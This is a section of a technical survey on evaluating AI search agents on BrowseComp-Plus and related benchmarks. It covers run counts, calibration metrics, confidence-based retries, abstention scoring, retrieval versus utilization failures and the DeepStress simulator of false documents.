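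The table extends this to other numbers of questions, assuming that search agents vary as much per question as the coding agents did.

| Difference to detect | 500 tasks | 830 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 runs | 22 runs | 177 runs |
| 2 points | 9 runs | 6 runs | 45 runs |
| 3 points | 4 runs | 3 runs | 20 runs |

The smallest run counts are slightly too low, because a standard deviation estimated from three or four runs is unreliable, and one or two more runs would be safer. The number of runs needed also depends heavily on the agent. Detecting a two-point difference on 500 tasks takes 2 runs at the lowest standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured and 13 at the highest. Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five runs for comparing configurations of their scientific agents.

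At the prices Chen and colleagues paid in 2025, six runs on all 830 questions would have cost about $2,200 with GPT-5 and $11,000 with Claude Opus 4. With GPT-5.4-nano and the folder design, at about five cents a question, six runs would cost about $250.

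## Whether stated confidence matches correctness

GPT-5's score of 70.12% on BrowseComp-Plus means about three in ten of its answers were wrong, but it doesn't help a user decide which ones to check. A confidence figure can help if the agent is right more often when the figure is higher.

Agents give a confidence score from 0% to 100% because the prompt asks for one. The model generates this number the same way it generates any other text, so a score of 90% need not mean a 90% chance of being right.

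### How evaluators calculate calibration error

An agent is well calibrated if it is right on about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence, and likewise at other levels. To measure this, evaluators sort the answers into groups, called bins, by stated confidence. For each bin *k*, they compare the average confidence, confₖ, with the share of right answers, accₖ. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers nₖ in each bin out of *N* in total:

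ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / *N*) · |accₖ − confₖ|

*LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark for long searches, uses this formula with five bins of equal width, the lowest running from 0% to 20%.

Chen and colleagues calculate calibration error on BrowseComp-Plus in the same way as Humanity's Last Exam, which squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root:

RMS error = √( Σₖ (nₖ / *N*) · (accₖ − confₖ)² )

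Root mean square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight, so with the same bins it is never smaller than the expected calibration error (ECE). According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page for *Humanity's Last Exam*, the calculation uses code by Hendrycks and others with its default settings. *AssertBench* (2025) includes a Python routine of the same type, which sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into bins with equal numbers of answers, adding any left over to the last bin.

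Bin size varies between papers that use this method. AssertBench puts 50 answers in a bin, and *TCSAlgBench* (2026) puts 40. Hendrycks's earlier work on image classifiers, such as *AugMix* (2019), used 100, which is probably the default. With 100 answers per bin, the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus would make eight bins.

In the invented example below, an agent answers 300 questions, sorted into three bins of 100.

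| Bin | Average confidence | Right answers | Gap (points) | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident 100 | 30% | 40% | 10 | 100 |
| Middle 100 | 70% | 50% | 20 | 400 |
| Most confident 100 | 95% | 55% | 40 | 1,600 |

The ECE is (10 + 20 + 40) / 3, or 23.3%. The RMS error is the square root of 2,100 / 3, or 26.5%. Neither number shows that the agent was underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two.

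With all 300 answers in one bin, average confidence would be 65% and accuracy 48.3%, so both formulas would give 16.7%. The lowest bin's underconfidence would offset some of the overconfidence elsewhere. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows the same effect on an image classifier. With 15 bins, its calibration error appeared to be about 2%, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

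Small bins can inflate calibration error, because chance alone produces gaps between stated confidence and accuracy. The accuracy in a bin of 100 answers has a standard error of up to five points, so even a perfectly calibrated agent would typically get an RMS error of three to five points on BrowseComp-Plus. Removing that much noise would lower GPT-5's 9.11% error by only about a point.

Missing confidence figures can matter much more. The BrowseComp-Plus judge records 100% when an agent gives no confidence, whereas the AssertBench routine drops such answers. Suppose 100 of the 830 answers had no stated confidence, were all wrong and were the only ones in their bin. Recording them as 100% would make the RMS error at least √(100/830), or 35%, even if the agent were perfectly calibrated on everything else. They would add only 12 points to the ECE.

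Published calibration errors for the same model can differ even when its accuracy is nearly the same. Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp*, a British government reimplementation of the benchmark, uses expected calibration error (ECE) because the original paper gives no formula. It measured a calibration error of 56% for GPT-4o without browsing, compared with 69% in the original, though the accuracy scores were only 0.3 points apart. For o1, the error was 48% in the reimplementation and 65% in the original, but the reimplementation covered only 100 questions.

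### Calibration on BrowseComp-Plus

The table shows the calibration errors that Chen and colleagues measured, with the models in order of their accuracy with the embedding retriever.

| Model | Accuracy with embedding search (%) | Error, no search (%) | Error, BM25 (%) | Error, embedding search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.12 | 24.57 | 13.50 | 9.11 |
| o3 | 63.49 | 14.07 | 12.58 | 16.77 |
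| gpt-oss-120B | 42.89 | 48.89 | 46.48 | 40.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.75 | 40.92 | 29.79 | 24.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36.14 | 11.95 | 22.00 | 12.79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.42 | 73.83 | 68.96 | 54.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.01 | 79.01 | 29.28 | 21.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.67 | 76.72 | 51.58 | 44.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.36 | 67.98 | 57.41 | 59.84 |

Among the runs with search, calibration error ranges from 9.11% for GPT-5 to 68.96% for GPT-4.1 with BM25. Accuracy predicts this error poorly. With the embedding retriever, Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 answered almost the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-4.1's calibration error was more than four times as large.

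Searching with the embedding model lowered the calibration error for seven of the nine models. The exceptions, o3 and Opus 4, had the lowest errors without search. Opus 4 answered only 2.42% of the questions correctly without search, but its average confidence can't have been above about 14%, because the RMS error is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Since its confidence was already low, search had little overconfidence to correct. Searching with BM25 nearly doubled its error.

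Search can lower calibration error by making more answers right or by making the agent less confident in its wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence must have fallen when it searched, because it averaged at most about 55% with the embedding retriever, and a closed-book calibration error of 79% is only possible with a higher average. GPT-4.1's confidence probably rose, since its accuracy increased by 32 points but its calibration error fell by only 19. Adding a document reader raised GPT-4.1's accuracy again, but its calibration error barely changed, falling from 54.67% to 54.28%.

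Other researchers found that search makes calibration worse. *Look It Up* (2025) tested models with and without web search on two calibration measures, one of them expected calibration error (ECE). With search, GPT-5 went from 0.10 to 0.17 on one measure and from 0.15 to 0.29 on the other, even though search made the models more accurate overall. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that search tools increased overconfidence, whereas tools for running code reduced it. Its explanation is that search results are noisy and ambiguous, while a program either works or fails.

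These findings are compatible because searching tends to raise confidence, so calibration improves only if accuracy rises by more. On BrowseComp-Plus, most models got nearly everything wrong without search, which left a lot of room for accuracy to rise. The models in *Look It Up* started out fairly well calibrated. In an extreme case, browsing raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original BrowseComp only from 0.6% to 1.9%, while its calibration error rose from 69% to 82%.

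Later models are still sometimes overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. Those answers averaged about 98% confidence, but about 82% were correct. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels, and was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

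### Ranking answers by confidence

A badly calibrated figure can still be useful if wrong answers get lower figures than right ones. This ability to separate the two is called discrimination. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ · P(c_right = c_wrong)

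An AUROC of 1 means an agent's stated confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that states 60% for every answer and is right 60% of the time has no calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its stated confidence doesn't help a user choose which answers to check. An agent that states 99% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong has an AUROC of 1, but its calibration error is large if it is usually wrong.

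Poor calibration is easier to fix than a low AUROC. A developer can test the agent on questions with known answers and replace each stated confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level. This correction doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidence levels.

A model can also have low calibration error by accident. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaced each model's stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam with a random number from 0 to 100. o3's calibration error was 36% with the random numbers and 34% with its own. o3 had looked much better calibrated than o1, whose error was 83%, but mainly because its stated confidence was spread more evenly, on a test where it was usually wrong.

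The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. *AugMix* explains that it equals the square of the RMS calibration error plus a term that is large when the stated confidences fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. The agent that always states 60% scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test without search, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, although Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model.

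### BrowseConf: trying again when confidence is low

*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for both properties in search agents. It ran gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 on BrowseComp with live Google search and a page reader, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Asking for a confidence didn't seem to lower accuracy, since DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 30.49%, compared with an official 30.0%.

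Both models were badly overconfident. When DeepSeek-V3.1, the better of the two, stated a confidence of 90% to 94%, it was right only 53.33% of the time. But the models' stated confidence still ranked their answers well. Accuracy was close to zero below 70% confidence, and above 95% it was more than double the models' overall average. The 95% to 99% range was one of the most used, so the result doesn't depend on a handful of answers.

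Ou and colleagues used this to decide when an agent should try again. If an answer's confidence reaches a threshold τ, the agent submits it. Otherwise it starts another attempt, up to ten, and if none reaches the threshold it submits the most confident answer. They chose τ on 500 questions from another dataset, as the lowest value at which the answers above it were at least *k*% more accurate than average, relative to that average:

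τ* = min { τ : (Acc(*C* ≥ τ) − Acc) / Acc ≥ *k* / 100 }

For example, if overall accuracy were 30% and *k* were 20, the answers above the threshold would have to be at least 36% accurate.

One BrowseComp question gives clues about a film director's family and career and asks for the director's short film about a bullied high schooler. On its first attempt, the agent took more than 70 steps and answered "Dead Kids", a feature film, with 82% confidence, which was below the threshold. The second attempt started from scratch and took 18 steps, and the agent correctly answered "Lipstick" with 96% confidence.

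Ou and colleagues tried three ways of restarting the agent: from scratch, with a summary of the previous attempt, or with its earlier answers and an instruction to treat them as wrong. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp and the average number of attempts per question.

| Method | gpt-oss-120B (%) | Attempts | DeepSeek-V3.1 (%) | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8 | 1 | 29.5 | 1 |
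| Majority vote | 47.5 | 10 | 36.7 | 10 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.2 | 10 | 38.7 | 10 |
| BrowseConf, fresh start | 52.1 | 3.76 | 41.3 | 5.67 |
| BrowseConf, with summary | 48.7 | 3.31 | 40.1 | 5.55 |
| BrowseConf, earlier answers ruled out | 54.5 | 3.87 | 41.8 | 5.72 |
| Right in at least one attempt | 70.3 | 10 | 68.6 | 10 |

Ruling out earlier answers raised gpt-oss-120B's score by 20.7 points with about 2.9 extra attempts per question, or roughly seven points per extra attempt. It raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score by 12.3 points with 4.7 extra attempts, or under three points each. Both models scored higher this way than with a majority vote among ten attempts, using roughly half as many attempts or fewer. These comparisons count attempts, not tokens or money, and later attempts were shorter when the agent received information from earlier ones.

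The last row shows any-run accuracy, the share of questions that at least one of ten attempts answered correctly. This is the highest accuracy that choosing among the attempts could achieve. When each new attempt started from scratch, BrowseConf achieved half of the possible gain for gpt-oss-120B and 30% for DeepSeek-V3.1. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly better with a majority vote (59.9%) than with the best form of BrowseConf (59.2%).

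Ou and colleagues warn that a summary may also make the agent overconfident in a wrong first answer, so that it stops early and repeats the mistake.

### Agents whose confidence doesn't separate answers

Confidence doesn't rank answers this well in every setting. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated the chance that a coding agent's finished work would pass its tests. The GPT agent's average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of the work passed. The estimates for successes and failures overlapped almost completely, so they would have given a retry rule like BrowseConf's little basis for choosing what to retry. When prompted to review the work as adversaries, the agents rated 45% of failures at 70% or higher, down from 72%.

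Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests one reason stated confidence can mislead. Each model answered a question and gave its confidence, and later chose whether to show that answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models without extended reasoning, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Its AUROC for correctness was only 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for a measure based on the probabilities the models assigned to each option.

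If the same is true of search agents, high stated confidence partly reflects an agent's tendency to stick with its answer, which makes it less useful for deciding whether to believe that answer. Kumaran's evidence is indirect because the study used fixed questions, mostly multiple choice, with no search tool. BrowseConf provides direct evidence, which suggests that stated confidence is a real but limited signal of correctness.

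### Agents that decline to answer

Sometimes the most useful reply an agent can give is that it doesn't know. Accuracy scores give this reply zero, the same as a wrong answer, so an agent that is only 5% sure raises its expected score by guessing. Measuring calibration error doesn't solve this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model could be wrong every time and still have zero calibration error by stating 0% confidence in each answer.

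The alternative is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns α points, a wrong one loses β, and declining earns γ. An agent with probability *p* of being right should answer only if

*p*α − (1 − *p*)β > γ, which means *p* > (β + γ) / (α + β)

Plain accuracy gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or for declining, so the agent should always guess. If a wrong answer instead loses a point and declining still scores zero, the agent should answer only when it is more than 50% sure.

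Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, stated payoffs like these in the prompt. In their main version, a correct answer earns 1 point (α), a wrong answer loses 1 (β) and declining earns 0.4 (γ), so the model should answer only if it is more than 70% confident. The prompt also tells the model to state its confidence and includes principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. They tested it on PopQA's factual questions with no search tool. When a model declined, they made it guess afterwards to see what answer it had held back.

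The table uses their results for GPT-5 mini. The last two columns apply scoring rules to those results, in points per 100 questions.

| Prompt | Questions answered (%) | Wrong among those (%) | Accuracy on all questions (%) | Score if declining earns 0 | Score if declining earns 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97.0 | 53.3 | 45.3 | −6.4 | −5.2 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29.0 | 22.0 | 22.6 | 16.2 | 44.6 |
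| I-CALM | 56.4 | 35.5 | 36.4 | 16.4 | 33.8 |

The plain prompt has the highest accuracy but falls behind under both penalties. I-CALM and simple permission tie if declining earns nothing. Simple permission scores much higher under the payoffs stated in I-CALM, because a reward of 0.4 for declining favours caution. But simple permission also made the model withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right, whereas I-CALM kept 81% of them. Because the choice of penalty can reverse a ranking, evaluators have to choose one that suits the use.

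BrowseComp-Plus can't test whether an agent knows when to stop looking, because every question has an answer in the collection. Ou and colleagues also instructed the agents to assume that every question could be answered and never to report otherwise.

*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tests agents on questions that their search tool can't answer. With an ordinary tool, which returns passages whether or not they are relevant, every agent gave false answers to a large share of these questions. The agents copied 65% of these false answers from irrelevant passages. In another condition, the tool refused, with an explanation, instead of returning such passages. Averaged over Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, agents then declined 83.7% of the questions, up from 24.4%, and answered 10.5% wrongly, down from 64.5%. With an instruction in the prompt but no refusing tool, they declined only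 32.3%.

The refusing tool is labelled an oracle, which suggests that it used advance information about which questions were unanswerable. A real search engine would sometimes refuse when the answer was available, so these gains are probably an upper limit.

Three other agents mostly ignored the tool's refusals. Search-R1 declined less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers to 94% of the questions, probably because its exact-match training reward gave no credit for answering "unknown". Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 are much stronger models, but the share of questions they declined rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. The prompt instruction made them decline more often than the refusing tool did, but still only on 17.3% of the questions.

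## What agents do during a run, and how they handle bad documents

An agent may answer wrongly because it never found the right document or because it found the document and misread it, and both failures score zero. Researchers can tell them apart by reading the trajectory, at least on BrowseComp-Plus, where people have marked the documents that contain each answer. Researchers can also plant bad documents in an agent's search results and watch what it does with them.

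### Whether the agent ever found the answer

Liu and Zhu analysed 4,980 runs, in which six open-weight agents each attempted all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions once. All six agents used the same ReAct harness, embedding retriever and document reader, with limits of 128 turns and 150 minutes per question. GPT-4o judged the answers. In the table, gold recall is the average share of a question's gold documents that the agent's searches returned. The last column gives the share of searches whose query was nearly identical to the previous one.

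| Agent | Accuracy (%) | Gold recall (%) | Incomplete runs (%) | Median searches | Repeated queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1 | 78.7 | 9.8 | 14 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 16.5 | 22 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6 | 75.4 | 0.7 | 21 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2 | 63.0 | 1.3 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2 | 64.2 | 38.0 | 30 | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38.0 | 52.0 | 12.8 | 33 | 5.0 |

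Liu and Zhu sorted every failure, including the incomplete runs, into two classes:

- In a **retrieval gap**, the searches never returned a gold document.
- In a **utilization gap**, the searches returned at least one gold document, but the agent still gave a wrong answer or none.

The human labels determine each failure's class, without relying on a language model's judgment of why a run went wrong. Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of failures for five of the agents and 48.0% for Kimi K2.6.

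In 55% to 67% of retrieval gaps, depending on the agent, the searches had returned no evidence documents. In the rest, the agent had found evidence for part of the question but not the document with the answer.

Utilization gaps also vary in whether the agent had retrieved every gold document. Kimi K2.6 had done so in 71.4% of its gaps, or about 95 of the 830 questions. gpt-oss-120B had missed some gold documents in 43.2% of its gaps, and a better search might have prevented some of those failures.

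Excluding incomplete runs lowers the share of retrieval gaps from 48.0% to 24.4% for Kimi K2.6 and from 56.9% to 39.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch. So when Kimi K2.6 gave a wrong answer, it had a gold document in its context about three times out of four. Most of its incomplete runs had no gold document in context.

Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by less than a point in accuracy, but Kimi K2.6 would gain more from reading its documents better, while DeepSeek V4 Pro would gain more from searching better.

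All six agents used the same retriever, yet their gold recall ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%. Liu and Zhu conclude that retrieval gaps come from the agents' queries, not the retriever. This explains why the agents differ, but a better retriever could still help all of them. Lee and colleagues added 28 points to GPT-5.4-nano's score by rewriting the index that BM25 searches, without changing the agent.

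Retrieval also matters when comparing agents on the same question. On the 366 questions where some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not, the agents that retrieved one were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. These agents almost never answered from memory, unlike GPT-5, which got 26.18% of the questions right with no search tool.

To estimate how many failures remain once a model has the evidence, Liu and Zhu gave GPT-4o all the evidence documents for each question. It answered 87.5% correctly, and 87.4% when they gave it only the gold documents. This is a limit on GPT-4o, although they treat it as a ceiling for the field. GPT-4.1 scored 93.49% in the same kind of test, and GPT-5.4 reached 94.94% while doing its own searching.

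Liu and Zhu also suggest that some failures are only a matter of formatting. They found that 17.7% to 19.9% of the wrong answers from three agents were close to the reference in string similarity, and they expect tidier output to recover roughly that share. This is probably too optimistic. The measure compares characters, so a wrong year, such as "1995" for "1994", has a similarity of 0.75 and would count as a formatting error. The judge was also free to accept an answer in a different format.

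### Long runs and late searches

In Liu and Zhu's runs, 77.5% to 93.6% of episodes (a search and the page reads after it) added no new evidence document. These percentages are high partly because each question has few evidence documents, 6.1 on average. An agent that searches 30 times could hardly have more than six episodes that add one, so at least 80% would add none even if every search were sensible. An episode that adds none can still help by ruling out a candidate or turning up a useful page that nobody marked as evidence.

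GLM 5.1 retrieved a gold document within five episodes on 51.9% of the questions, and Tongyi DeepResearch did so on 28.8%. After 25 episodes, every agent was within 4 to 10 percentage points of its final share, which ranged from 59.6% to 86.0% across agents.

Failed runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, but they found their last new piece of evidence only 0.6 to 6.7 episodes later than successful runs did. They then continued with a long stretch of searches that found nothing new. Over all runs, the median length of this stretch was one episode for GLM 5.1 and 19 for gpt-oss-120B.

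When agents disagreed on a question, the ones that got it right made 14 fewer searches on average. Liu and Zhu read this only as an association. It doesn't show that long searches cause failure, since an agent that hasn't found the answer keeps looking.

The fruitless searches do use up context. Search excerpts took up 66% to 85% of the agents' context, while the documents they chose to open took up 2% to 16%. Tongyi DeepResearch, which often ran out of context, was at the top of the range for excerpts. A harness would save more context by deleting old excerpts than by limiting page reads.

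### Two agents with opposite habits

Liu and Zhu classified each new query by how many words it shared with the previous one. Kimi K2.6 switched to a new angle in 70.1% of these queries and GLM 5.1 in 47.5%. GLM 5.1 tended to settle on a candidate answer early and then check it.

Each habit fails in a different way. One question asks the agent to follow a chain that includes the author of a 2020 article and the co-creator of an audio work shown at the Tribeca festival. GLM 5.1 identified the interviewer first, then identified the author as Anjuan Simmons, and finished in 19 turns. Kimi K2.6 kept guessing at later links in the chain, such as the game *Animal Crossing* and the life skill "patience", and made 90 searches without finding the author.

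Another question asks for a state bird and gives clues about the height of the capitol, population growth, the year the governor married and a border with a region of a neighbouring country. The state is Idaho, and the answer is the mountain bluebird. Kimi K2.6 went through candidate states one at a time until one fitted. GLM 5.1 took the border clue to mean the state could be outside the United States, settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away each remaining clue and answered "Himalayan monal". The two agents made almost the same number of searches, 37 and 38.

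Across the benchmark, GLM 5.1 was right on 109 questions that Kimi K2.6 got wrong, and Kimi K2.6 was right on 68 that GLM 5.1 got wrong. McNemar's test gives 41² / 177, or about 9.5, so GLM 5.1's five-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The 68 questions that only Kimi K2.6 solved show that neither habit is better for every question.

### 63 failures on the live web

Liu and Zhu repeated part of their analysis with a commercial search service and 200 questions from the original BrowseComp. Four agents finished within the budget. The web has no marked documents, so a language model judged whether each agent had gathered enough facts to answer. Retrieval gaps made up 68% to 88% of the errors, more than on BrowseComp-Plus. This evidence is weaker because it relies on a model's judgments instead of human labels.

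Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *From Crawled to Published*, studied failures on the live web by examining agents' final answers. They were building a system in which publishers serve passages directly to AI agents. As a baseline, they ran an ordinary web-search agent using GPT-5-mini on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions. The harness forced the agent to search every time, and the prompt told it to use only what it found and to commit to a single answer.

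The agent failed on 63 questions. On 33 of them, it reported that it had found no source that met every condition. On the other 30, it settled on a wrong candidate that met some of the conditions, and it cited at least one page each time. For example, when asked for a performer's birth name, it gave the singer Amaarae's instead of the correct answer, Emmanuel Kwesi Danso Arthur Junior.

The two sets of failures are almost equal in size, but they don't correspond to Liu and Zhu's retrieval and utilization gaps. An agent that names the wrong singer may never have found a page about the right one. Chen, Bilal and colleagues recorded which pages the agent cited, and there is no complete list of the pages on the live web that would have been enough to answer the question.

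For a user, the 33 admissions are much better than the 30 wrong names, and the agent made them even though it was told to commit to an answer. Payoffs like those Zong and colleagues used would credit the agent for the admissions.

### Citations as a sign of correctness

All 30 wrong answers had a citation, but so did 96% to 100% of this agent's answers overall when search was forced, depending on the benchmark. If right and wrong answers both cite a source, the presence of a citation doesn't help a reader tell them apart.

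An agent that cites more of the evidence doesn't necessarily answer more questions correctly. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss-120B found similar shares of the evidence. Opus 4 cited more of it, with a citation recall of 36.67% against 29.33%, or roughly 2.2 evidence documents per question against 1.8, but it answered fewer questions correctly.

The same mismatch appears across the other models. o3 was the second most accurate agent, at 63.49%, but cited only 59.84% of the evidence documents it had retrieved. Qwen3-32B answered only 10.36% of the questions correctly but cited 70.13% of its retrieved evidence. Across the nine models with citation scores, the rank correlation between accuracy and the share of retrieved evidence cited is about −0.1, or practically no relationship.

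Citation recall and accuracy have a rank correlation of about 0.8, probably in large part because an agent can only cite what it has found, and agents that find more evidence answer more questions correctly. Someone reading a single answer can't use citation recall, because calculating it requires the full list of evidence documents.

These figures are averages for whole models, so they can't show whether a single agent's well-cited answers are right more often than its poorly cited ones. They may not be, because a wrong candidate usually fits several of a question's clues. An agent can cite accurate pages for all of those clues and have no page for the one that rules the candidate out. The uncited clues are therefore the best ones to check first in a BrowseComp answer.

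Citations make it easier to check an answer, but they aren't evidence that it is right.

### DeepStress: a simulated search engine

The documents in all these runs were ordinary web pages, and most were presumably accurate. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) tested what agents do when the documents are bad. They replaced the search tool with a simulator that uses Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight Google model, to write one new document of 80 to 140 words for every query.

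The simulator controls three properties of each document separately:

1. **Trustworthiness** is how credible the source looks. An untrustworthy document comes from a site on a public list of fake and misleading websites, and has a sensational style. One such document on the composer Debussy begins "OMG you won't believe" and calls his use of the orchestra scandalous, though its facts are right.
2. **Relevance** is whether the document addresses the query. An irrelevant one is an accurate text written for a different question.
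3. **Factuality** is whether the claims are true. For accurate documents, the simulator works from the benchmark's own evidence. For false ones, its instructions are to introduce severe errors, so Debussy becomes a Baroque composer who wrote only for the harpsichord.

Before each search, the simulator draws each property at random, with a probability the researchers set. They tested probabilities of 0%, 50% and 100%, changing one property at a time and keeping the other two at 100%, which gives seven conditions. In each condition, they ran 12 systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, for a total of 33,600 runs with up to 100 searches each.

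Six of the systems were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The others were small open-weight search agents: Search-R1, AutoRefine, ASearcher, DR-Tulu with and without its written reasoning, and SpiqaDR, which the researchers trained themselves. All of them are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

Three annotators checked a sample of 50 documents. Their judgments matched the intended trustworthiness 96.4% of the time and the intended factuality 85.5% of the time. In nearly all the factuality mismatches, the annotators found errors in documents that were meant to be accurate.

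The simulator is also much easier to search than the real BrowseComp-Plus. With good documents, the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 answered 80.2% of the questions correctly across HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus. Even if it got every HotpotQA question right, it must have scored at least 60% on the BrowseComp-Plus questions. Chen and colleagues measured 10.36% on the real benchmark for a version more than four times as large. Because the simulator writes its document from the right evidence even when the query is poor, DeepStress tests how agents handle documents but not how well they find them.

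### Five ways for a run to end

Rousseau and colleagues sorted the runs by whether the agent answered correctly, answered wrongly, said it didn't know, reached the limit of 100 searches, or stopped without putting an answer in the required format. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome when every document was false, with accuracy on good documents for comparison.

| System | Correct, good documents | Correct, false documents | Wrong | Declined | Reached limit | No valid answer |
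|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (medium) | 82.8 | 23.8 | 44.0 | 30.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-mini (low) | 71.0 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 45.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-mini (high) | 63.2 | 24.2 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 63.5 | 0.0 |
| Search-R1 | 80.2 | 10.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SpiqaDR | 61.0 | 4.8 | 79.8 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| DR-Tulu | 59.8 | 11.1 | 59.1 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 27.3 |

Search-R1 never declined to answer. GPT-5-mini often declined at low reasoning effort, but at high effort it kept searching until it hit the limit. This happened on 32.0% of questions even when all the documents were good, which is why its accuracy with good documents was lower at high effort than at low effort.

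When the systems were given false documents, their correct answers came almost entirely from memory. With no document stating the truth, they averaged 33.75% correct on HotpotQA and 0.33% on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5-mini at medium effort got 60% of the HotpotQA questions right in this condition and 65.5% with no search tool, so the false documents lowered its score by only 5.5 points. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that nobody should evaluate search agents on HotpotQA without a closed-book run.

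Agents handled irrelevant documents better than false ones. SpiqaDR declined to answer 38.0% of questions when every document was irrelevant and 15.2% when every document was relevant but false. Search-R1 still answered 79.2% of questions incorrectly when it retrieved only irrelevant documents.

When only half the documents were false, an agent could work out the truth by searching several times, because the false documents contradicted one another and the accurate ones agreed. GPT-5-mini's accuracy at medium effort fell only from 81.0% to 68.2%. Search-R1's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 51.0%, and all its other answers were wrong.

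The junk websites had the least effect. When every source looked disreputable, Search-R1's accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 79.0%, while GPT-5-mini at high effort fell from 63.2% to 33.0% and reached the search limit on 62.7% of the questions. The junk pages in this condition were factually accurate, so the agent that ignored the warning signs scored higher. Trusting such pages on the real web would often be a mistake, but scoring on accuracy alone would reward it here.

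For this reason, the researchers propose a reliability-aware score. For each condition, they multiply the shares of documents that were trustworthy, relevant and accurate to get a reliability ρ between 0 and 1. Then each run scores as follows:

score = 1 for a correct answer; 1 − ρ for declining or reaching the limit; 0 for a wrong or invalid answer

If half the documents are false and all are relevant and trustworthy, ρ is 0.5, and declining earns half a point. If all the documents are bad in one respect, ρ is 0, and declining earns a full point.

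The average accuracy of the 12 systems fell from 66% with good documents to 30% across the three conditions with the worst documents, but their average reliability-aware score fell only from 0.66 to 0.60. Search-R1's score fell from 0.80 to 0.37. GPT-5-mini at high effort had the highest score, 0.96, although only 27% of its answers were correct. Most of that credit came from running out of searches. The same model at low effort scored 0.90 at about a twentieth of the cost, and it told the user that it didn't know.

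### What changes with the budget

The limit of 100 searches affects the outcomes, so Rousseau and colleagues recalculated them for lower limits. For example, a run that answered after 30 searches counts as over a limit of 20. This method has the same weakness as Liu and Zhu's estimate for their lower caps, because an agent that knew it had only 20 searches might have used them differently.

With a small search budget, many runs by the systems that search most end because they reach the limit. Accuracy rises with the budget for every kind of system, but at different rates. Most of the small open-weight agents make few searches and reach their final accuracy at small budgets. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini at high effort keep improving up to large budgets, so the accuracy ranking doesn't settle until about 50 searches. A limit of 10 searches would underrate the agents that search more.

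The ranking by reliability-aware score settles at about 10 searches, because a run that reaches the limit on bad documents still earns partial credit. The exceptions are DR-Tulu and ASearcher, whose scores fall with more searches because more of their runs end without a valid answer.

### How queries change when the results are bad

Some agents react to poor results by writing different queries. GPT-5-nano put part of its query in quotation marks, to ask for an exact phrase, in about 30% of searches when the documents were good and about 50% when they were all irrelevant. ASearcher and GPT-5-mini used quotation marks often in every condition. SpiqaDR almost never used them, probably because it trained with an embedding retriever, which gives them no special treatment.

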